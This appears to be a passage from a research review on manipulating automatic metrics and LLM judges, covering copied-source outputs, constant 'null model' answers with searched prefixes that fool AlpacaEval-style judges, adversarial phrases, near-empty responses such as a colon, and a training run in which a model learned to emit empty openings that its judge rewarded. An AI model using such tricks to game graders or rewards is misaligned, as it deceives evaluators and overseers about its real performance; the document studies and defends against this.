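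AI Reviewer has a different safeguard, a second model that combines the individual reviews without seeing the inserted text. When GPT-4.1 estimated ratings from the written reviews alone, AI Reviewer's average rose by 0.72 points instead of 1.32. Teo and colleagues suggest that the second model helped, along with a limitations section that the inserted text didn't target. This safeguard can't fully solve the problem, though, because the reviews the second model reads may already be too favourable.

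## Constant, copied and near-empty answers that earn high scores

An answer can earn an undeserved high score even if it contains no text addressed to the evaluator. It may be a copy of the source, a fixed text reused for every input, or a single punctuation mark. Such answers have little or no merit, so a high score for one is usually easy to recognise as a mistake.

### Copying the source

He et al. submitted untranslated German sentences as English "translations" and whole news articles as "summaries". Several metrics scored these copies of the source text above the human-written texts.

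| Task and metric | Human text | Copied source |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, COMET without a reference | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| Translation, COMET with a reference | 0.531 | −0.079 |
| Summary, BARTScore faithfulness | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| Summary, BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Summary, BERTScore F | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Summary, UniEval overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |

The reference-free COMET compares the embeddings of the source and the translation. A copy of the source has the same embedding as the source, so it matches more closely than any real translation, and nothing in the calculation checks which language the output is in. The rise is small, but a useless output should have scored far lower. When COMET was also given an English reference, the score fell sharply, as it should.

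BARTScore's faithfulness variant rewards copying because BART can easily predict a text it has just read. The typical probability per token was about 25% for the human summaries and 69% for the copies. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them gives the human summaries the higher score (−83, against −166 for the copies), but a sum also favours very short summaries.

BERTScore's recall rises because a full article contains a good match for almost everything in the reference. Its precision falls from 0.181 to −0.177, which lowers F. But using F doesn't prevent a full article from scoring higher on every metric, since BARTScore's F rises slightly, from −2.98 to −2.93.

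UniEval's result is easier to defend because a copied news article is coherent, is consistent with itself and includes the relevant points. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the copy doesn't really fail any of UniEval's four questions. The overall score is still misleading because none of those questions is about whether the summary is short.

Simple programs can catch these copies. He et al. suggest that contest organisers check the language of translations, check that summaries have a plausible length, and reject submissions that match the source. The language check is still useful for newer metrics, because xCOMET gives high scores to translations in the wrong language. Rejecting submissions that match the source needs more care with summaries, because the opening sentences of a news article are often a reasonable summary of it.

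### The same answer to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. They tested it on three benchmarks with GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from November 2023, as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a system's answers to 805 requests with answers from GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto does the same for 500 harder requests, and MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10.

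Plain self-praise, which had earned high scores from UniEval, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt did much better, because the judge treated a fake comparison as the real one. An automatic search then found a prefix that raised the scores further. The search used at most ten requests from a different public dataset, so the method didn't depend on seeing the benchmark's questions.

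| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified system before October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Constant answer, written by hand | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Constant answer, after automatic search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, the constant answer scored as well as the best real system, within statistical error. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running such benchmarks, the judge writes its own answer to each request before giving a verdict. This precaution evidently didn't prevent the constant answer from scoring well.

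AlpacaEval's length correction made the result worse by raising the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. The constant answer was short, so the correction compensated for its length, although a longer version of the same text would have been just as worthless. In the simplified formula given earlier, b·d was about −0.65, and the correction set it to zero.

The benchmarks have changed since then, but the main changes don't address this trick. *JudgeArena* still lists GPT-4-1106-Preview, the judge that Zheng, Pang and colleagues fooled, as AlpacaEval's original default. Arena-Hard v2.0 has new opponents and uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes its 750 requests as 500 hard questions and 250 creative writing tasks. Arena-Hard v2.0 also adjusts for length and formatting, but the AlpacaEval result shows that a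 length adjustment can help a short constant answer. Researchers, including Norman and colleagues, now also use MT-Bench to test the judges themselves.

It is still unknown whether the newer judges would give the constant answer high scores. Organisers can catch the crude version by checking whether a system gives the same answer to different requests, but Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that a cheat could use a language model to write less noticeable versions.

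### Generic phrases

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) added a short phrase to the end of otherwise unchanged texts. They built each phrase one word at a time, searching for the English word that most raised the scores given by FlanT5-XL, a small judge model with 3 billion parameters. They ran the search on 40 summaries or 24 dialogue replies, then tested the phrase on other texts.

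The table shows how four-word phrases affect two ways of judging. In absolute scoring, the judge rates one text from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the figure is the average probability, in percent, that the judge prefers the text with the phrase. The two scales aren't comparable, so the table also shows how much of the possible gain each phrase achieved.

| Quality judged | Absolute score | Share of possible gain | Pairwise preference | Share of possible gain |
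|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 80% | 50.0 → 51.3 | 3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 42% | 50.0 → 57.1 | 14% |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 82% | 50.0 → 53.9 | 8% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 66% | 50.0 → 54.1 | 8% |

Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase works more easily in absolute scoring, where it only has to push the judge towards a high number, than in a comparison, where it has to make the text look better than any other text it is paired with.

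Running both orders adds further protection. Let F(a, b) be the probability that the judge prefers the first text when it sees a and then b. The preference for text x over text y is

$$p=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(x,y)+1-F(y,x)\big]$$

Suppose x and y are equally good, and adding a phrase to x only makes the judge more likely to favour whichever text comes first. F, the probability that the judge picks the first text, might rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in both orders. But p, the probability that it picks x, averaged over both orders, would stay at 0.5, because x gains 0.2 when it comes first and loses 0.2 when it comes second.

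FlanT5-XL's absolute scoring was much easier to manipulate than its comparisons even on dialogue, where the two had almost equal correlations with human ratings (0.362 and 0.388). On summaries, poor absolute scoring might explain the difference, since its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.246 with human ratings, compared with 0.546 for comparisons.

The phrases for absolute scoring often also worked on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, especially when these models rated the continuity of dialogue. They worked less well when the more powerful judges rated overall quality, and results on summaries were mixed.

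Pairwise comparison isn't a complete defence. AlpacaEval uses it, and the null model still succeeded there by replacing the real comparison with a fake one, so its answer didn't have to look better than its opponent's.

Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by their high perplexity, since a string of unrelated words is improbable. In a test where half the texts contained a phrase, the best result was a recall of 85.1% with a precision of 78.5%. A detector with those results would also flag about 23% of the texts without a phrase. For two-word phrases aimed at the overall quality of summaries, precision was only 53.9%, compared with 50% for flagging every text.

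### Near-empty answers to questions with a known solution

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether near-empty responses can fool even judges that are given the correct answer. Each judge received a question, its correct answer and a response, and was asked whether the response was right. The ten responses tested included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The questions came from five datasets, three of them in mathematics.

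The first two columns of figures cover all ten responses and all five datasets. The last two are for the school maths problems in GSM8K. Each figure is the percentage of responses that the judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Colon, GSM8K | "Solution", GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 24.4 | 40.1 |
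| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 16.9 | 29.3 |

An average across datasets can hide a serious weakness on one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as an answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a high-school mathematics dataset, but never did so on one set of general questions.

Ordinary validation wouldn't have exposed the problem either. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A judge can be this accurate on real answers and still accept most responses that don't attempt the question.

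Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more near-empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion, which accepted fairly few and had good accuracy. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its agreement with people was close to chance.

Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. One possible explanation for the high rates is that a capable judge solves the problem itself, finds that its solution matches the reference and outputs "yes" without properly checking the response. Without the question, it can only compare the response with the reference. This can't be the whole explanation, because acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions.

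*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) repeats the test with the same ten responses on newer open-weight judges. It reports the failure rate, which is the percentage of questions for which the judge accepted at least one of the ten. AIME is a set of competition problems.

| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.3 | 89.3 | 97.9 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.8 | 82.9 | 98.3 | 79.2 |
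| Gemma 3 4B | 41.6 | 60.7 | 92.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7 | 68.0 | 98.7 | 45.6 |

These rates are high partly because they count a question if the judge accepted at least one of ten responses. A judge that accepted each response 20% of the time, independently of the others, would be counted on 89% of questions. The judges also had to answer without reasoning first, and Li, Wu and Liu didn't test commercial models. The weakness persisted in newer open models, but these results don't show how common it is in the leading judges of 2026.

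The two papers also report different results for Omni-Judge, a model trained to check mathematical answers. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted 14.3% of near-empty responses on average, while Li, Wu and Liu found that it accepted almost none. Different prompts or ways of reading the verdict could explain this, so an acceptance rate may not hold for the same judge in another set-up.

### What changes when a metric becomes a training target

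Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident while using reinforcement learning to train a model. As the judge, Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with the reference and rewarded those it accepted. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had stopped solving problems and was writing only opening phrases, which the judge kept accepting.

Nobody had designed an attack, but training amounts to a search for the judge's mistakes, because the model's answers vary at random and any variation that earns more reward becomes more common. Suppose a weak model solves 15% of its problems when it tries, and the judge approves empty answers half the time. A real attempt then earns 0.15 points on average, and an empty answer earns 0.50. If the model initially leaves one answer in a thousand empty, a training run of 8,000 answers would contain about eight empty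 ones even before training made them more common. A validation set of 500 answers would probably contain none.

A judge that sometimes rewards empty answers can badly harm the training of a weak model but be harmless for one that solves 90% of its problems, because the stronger model would lose reward by leaving its answers empty.

Li, Wu and Liu's experiments fit this account. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. On MATH, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, as did 3 of 10 on GSM8K. Empty answers made up 88% of the wrong answers that the judge approved. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the judge approved 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, all below the threshold.

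Half of the small model's MATH runs stayed below the threshold with the same judge, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Passing a fixed stress test is also weak evidence that a judge is robust. Li, Wu and Liu found that another judge, General-Verifier, accepted almost none of the ten near-empty responses, yet all five training runs that used it collapsed. General-Verifier approved solutions that broke off before reaching an answer, because it made up the missing answer.

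### Retrained judges and input filters

Zhao and colleagues trained a more resistant judge by adding 20,000 new examples to a set of 160,000 graded answers. Each new example consisted only of the first sentence of a model's solution. They labelled all of these wrong, because such a sentence typically describes what the solution will do without doing any of it. None of the new examples matched any of the ten test responses.

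| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained with the 20,000 first sentences as well | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training in grading produced most of the improvement. The added sentences mainly removed the remaining weaknesses and barely reduced agreement with human judges.

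Li, Wu and Liu tested a retrained judge in actual training runs, which is stronger evidence. They retrained Qwen3-30B on meaningless texts found by an automatic search, together with ordinary right and wrong answers. None of the ten runs on either dataset collapsed. On MATH, the average number of wrong answers the judge approved per run fell from 655 to 42, and the share of answers that were actually correct rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. In two of the ten MATH runs, however, the answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average.

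The variety of the training examples can matter more than their number. When Li, Wu and Liu retrained Omni-Judge on a collection dominated by a few types of text, the share of unfamiliar texts it accepted didn't fall (30% before and 32% after). Giving nine types equal weight reduced that share to 10%.

Filtering the input had equally uneven results. Li, Wu and Liu removed test texts that contained special symbols, formatting markers or words that resemble a verdict. Omni-Judge's acceptance rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also accepted ordinary words. Many of the texts they found also have low perplexity, so a perplexity filter like the one Raina and colleagues tried would probably miss them.

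In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences against 15 kinds of manipulation. Two of the more effective were splitting the text into different tokens and asking another language model to look for manipulation, but the defences often made judging less accurate or less practical. The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt also strongly affected how easy the judge was to manipulate.

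Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts doesn't reliably help. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for near-empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. They recommend not showing the judge the question when the task is mathematics, but many answers in other subjects can't be graded without it.

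A much easier precaution is to have a program give empty answers no reward. This would have blocked most of the wrong approvals in Li, Wu and Liu's unprotected runs. But training would still have rewarded any other answers the judge wrongly approved, so developers would still need to read samples of the model's answers and watch for a sudden drop in their length.

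## How far the stress-test results can be trusted

BLEU passed every translation test that He and colleagues ran, but its scores agree less well with human ratings than the scores of metrics that failed some of those tests.

The design of the tests explains the result. Almost any damage to a text breaks some of the word sequences that BLEU counts. The suite doesn't test harmless rewording, which breaks them too.

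In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) included rewording in their stress test. They had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase (level 0) to severe invention (level 5), and measured how closely each metric's scores tracked these levels. BLEU's correlation with the levels was low or negative, as was its correlation with human ratings.

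Agreement with human ratings isn't enough either, because a metric can correlate well with ratings of a quality it doesn't measure. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes work by Ernst and colleagues on this problem. If the systems that write relevant summaries also write fluent ones, for example, a metric that responds only to fluency will seem to measure relevance. Ernst and colleagues therefore compute the correlation only among summaries with similar ratings on the other quality, in this case fluency.

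### Invented errors and real ones

He et al. admit that their synthetic data cover real-world errors poorly. The data can still reveal defects, since a metric that rewards a missing ending is flawed however rarely systems leave endings out. But the share of synthetic errors that a metric misses may be very different from the share of real errors it would miss.

*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares bugs written by a model with those in real students' code. Annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written submissions for human work, and rated the model's submissions more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78). But faulty conditions and boundary errors made up 68% of the model's bugs, while 28% of the real submissions fell into a catch-all category. Artificial errors can therefore look realistic individually even if the mix of error types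 is unrealistic.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a similar comparison for judges, using students' mathematical reasoning and synthetic solutions, and finds that judges do substantially worse on the students' work. Success on model-written errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can mark human work.

Inserted errors can also be too easy to spot. Teo and colleagues put 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers to test whether review systems would find them. People who checked 50 of the contradictions rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences. A system may flag a sentence because it fits badly rather than because it contradicts the paper, so its detection rate may be too high.

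The rate also depends on which errors the researchers choose. In their first method, Teo and colleagues sometimes contradicted a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor implementation detail. They now map how each paper's statements support its main claims, and treat errors further from a main claim as less serious. Review systems found fewer of these less serious errors.

Eigler and colleagues tested whether synthetic damage can replace human ratings for choosing a metric. They ranked versions of seven metrics by agreement with the damage levels, ranked them again by agreement with human ratings, and correlated the two rankings. The ranges below cover three rewriting models, each with and without examples in its prompt.

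| Task | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions, in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Answers to reading questions (MOCHA) | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| News summaries (RoSE) | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |

The Ukrainian figures overstate the agreement between the two rankings, because ROUGE's default settings discard Cyrillic letters, which puts ROUGE near the bottom of both. Eigler and colleagues call synthetic validation a reliable proxy for human judgment. The table supports this claim for the Czech questions, but not for summaries or translation in general.

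### Harmless edits that change quality

An invariance test is valid only if the edit leaves quality unchanged under the judge's own criteria. In the MAWILE demonstration, the planning model left out a test that changes an answer's length, because the rubric rewarded depth. Hassell and colleagues let the user review such choices before the tests run.

The essay tests in the Judge Reliability Harness are more doubtful. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, shorten and expand school essays, and expected the marks to stay the same. But PERSUADE assesses writing quality, and a model's paraphrase may fix a weak essay's grammar, so a judge that raised the mark could have been right.

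Chen and colleagues had three annotators check 190 supposedly harmless edits to scientific claims. They dropped any type of edit with average annotator agreement below 0.75.

| Edit | Items | Agreement | Usable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Formality | 55 | 0.98 | 54 |
| Order of clauses | 23 | 0.97 | 22 |
| Padding | 59 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Added detail | 33 | 0.40 | 0 |

Nearly all the losses came from edits that changed length. In an early batch of 46, most annotators thought 67% of the edited sentences made a different claim from the original. The model had padded them with phrases such as "as is often observed", which add a new claim. Revising its instructions three times didn't stop this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the share to 11%.

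Small wording changes carry a similar risk. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool for making harmless edits. A language model classified all of the layout changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of the word-level changes. If those classifications are right, a judge could change its verdict on up to 26% of the word-level edits without making a mistake.

### The model that writes the edits

Hassell and colleagues ran their tests with edits from two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, both following the same list of edit types. Switching between the two models changed the share of harmful edits that judges detected by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The share of verdicts that changed after harmless edits differed by only 0.5 points.

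The choice of model to make the edits affected some judges much more than others. On maths solutions, DeepSeek's detection rate was 48.6% with Qwen's edits and 67.6% with Kimi's, while Gemma's changed by less than a percentage point. On both tasks, the three judges ranked in the same order by detection rate whichever model made the edits. Comparisons of judges on the same edits may therefore be reliable even if the individual rates aren't.

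*Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) warns that the design of an edit can favour particular metrics and recommends using several kinds of edits.

A faulty generator can also create a spurious effect. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, reports such a case from his own work. When judges had to choose between correct and false answers, the judge GLM chose correctly 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap appeared with both 50 and 500 items, but it vanished when a different model wrote the false answers. This suggested that GLM had trouble with false answers written by one particular model.

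The cause was a setting that cut off the model writing the false answers after five tokens, so the larger sample had only measured the effect of this fault more precisely. When Ballı read the false answers, 81% were cut-off openings such as "Of course" and 12% were copies of the correct answer. After he fixed the setting, GLM's accuracy rose to 100% on 80 items.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before computing anything. To have probability C of seeing at least one faulty item, when a share p of items is faulty, a researcher must read

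$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

items. For 99% confidence, that means 13 items if 30% are faulty, but 44 if 10% are. For rule-based edits, a program can at least compare the two texts. In Ballı's trial it caught all 20 cases, out of 50, in which the rule had changed nothing. It can't tell whether a changed text is actually worse.

### Ten items are too few

Dev and colleagues used ten items for most of their tests, because of the cost. For a small sample, a reasonable 95% interval is Wilson's, where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96:

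$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a judge is right on 4 of 10 items, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 17% to 69%. The usual textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, can be badly wrong with so few items. For a judge that is right on all ten, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's starts at 72%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on such normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred items.

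Three judges each gave correct verdicts on 14 of the 16 damaged agent transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. The confidence intervals for these accuracy rates are 64–97% and 44–86%. Because all the judges saw the same transcripts, a fairer comparison of Opus with another judge uses only the transcripts on which they differed. The result most unfavourable to Opus would be three differences, with the other judge right each time. If the two judges were equally accurate, three differences would all favour the same judge a quarter of the time, so this test couldn't establish that Opus was worse.

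Making several damaged copies of each text doesn't fully solve the problem. KC's 200 verdicts per language came from ten original answers. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of just 0.1, those 200 give about as much information as 69 independent verdicts (200/(1 + 19 × 0.1)).

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the order of the rubric's criteria affects a judge. In the MAWILE demonstration on 250 items, reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of verdicts (about 40 items), and identical reruns changed 4.0% (10 items). Subtracting the rerun changes leaves about 30 items, or 12 percentage points.

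The interval depends on how far the two groups overlap. Let b be the number of items that flipped only after reordering and c the number that flipped only on the rerun. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The interval is widest, from 6.7 to 17.3 points, if no item flipped both times, so that b = 40 and c = 10. Reordering also had the highest flip rate of the nine harmless edits in the demonstration, and a result picked for being the highest is more likely to be partly luck. Replacing 1.96 with 2.77 to allow for nine comparisons widens the interval to about 4 to 20 points, which stays above zero, so the effect still looks real.

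With 50 items and the same rates, there would be 8 flips after reordering and 2 on the rerun. The formula gives an interval of 0.1 to 23.9 points for the difference, which just excludes zero. But if each of the ten flips were equally likely to come from the reordering or the rerun, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time, so the developer shouldn't conclude anything yet.

To plan a larger test, let ψ be the share of items on which the two conditions differ and d the difference to be detected. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items is roughly

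$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

The last row of the table uses the corresponding formula for separate samples.

| Ten-point difference to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 4% flips on reruns, 14% after an edit, no overlap | about 140 |
| Two judges detect 60% and 70%, and differ on 20% of the items | about 155 |
| Same two judges, but differing on 30% of the items | about 235 |
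| Same two judges, each tested on different items | about 355 per judge |

Comparing two judges on the same items can more than halve the work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends these paired comparisons, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

These calculations assume that the successes were counted correctly. In Teo and colleagues' benchmark, the language model o3 decided whether a review had found the inserted contradiction. In a check, o3 recognised 86.8% of the correct detections, so a system that found half the contradictions would appear to find about 43%.

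Such errors can create false differences between systems. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with people. This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic preference looks significant. Arawjo proposes having people score a sample of the items, using their scores to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the full results.

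### Rejecting a judge before deployment

In *Noise-Response Calibration* (March 2026), Khomiakov and Frellsen propose that a judge should have to pass a stress test before it is used for a task. They measure its accuracy on clean inputs, then add increasing amounts of noise, repeating each level five times, and fit a straight line to accuracy against noise. The judge passes for that task only if the line has a statistically significant downward slope. They argue that a judge that fails may be relying on memorised associations or other shortcuts instead of the input.

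One study tested GPT-5 mini with 20 worked examples in its prompt. Typos and missing words significantly reduced its accuracy on all four text datasets, where the task was to classify sentiment. On tables of data, random changes to the numbers significantly reduced accuracy in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number.

Some of those 49 tasks may have been counted by chance. A task counted if either of two kinds of noise had a significant effect, so we would expect up to about 10% of unaffected tasks, or 13 in 138, to be counted as well.

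The evidence that failing the test predicts low accuracy is also weak. On clean test data, the judge's median accuracy was 61.8% on tasks where noise had no significant effect and 69.1% on the others. The 95% interval for the difference is −3.6 to 18.6 points, which includes zero.

The procedure assumes that the noise removes information the judge needs. Khomiakov and Frellsen changed only the numbers in the tables, so a good judge could ignore the noise if the answer depended on a categorical column. With text, a judge that could read through typos might fail the test, while a fragile one would pass for much the same reason that BLEU passes He and colleagues' tests. The procedure also needs correct labels to measure accuracy, although it is meant for cases where trusted labels are scarce.

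None of these tasks involved scoring generated text. To use the method for that, a developer would need to replace random noise with graded versions of the errors the judge is supposed to catch. Even then, a pass would apply only to the kinds of damage tested, as Khomiakov and Frellsen say of their own test.
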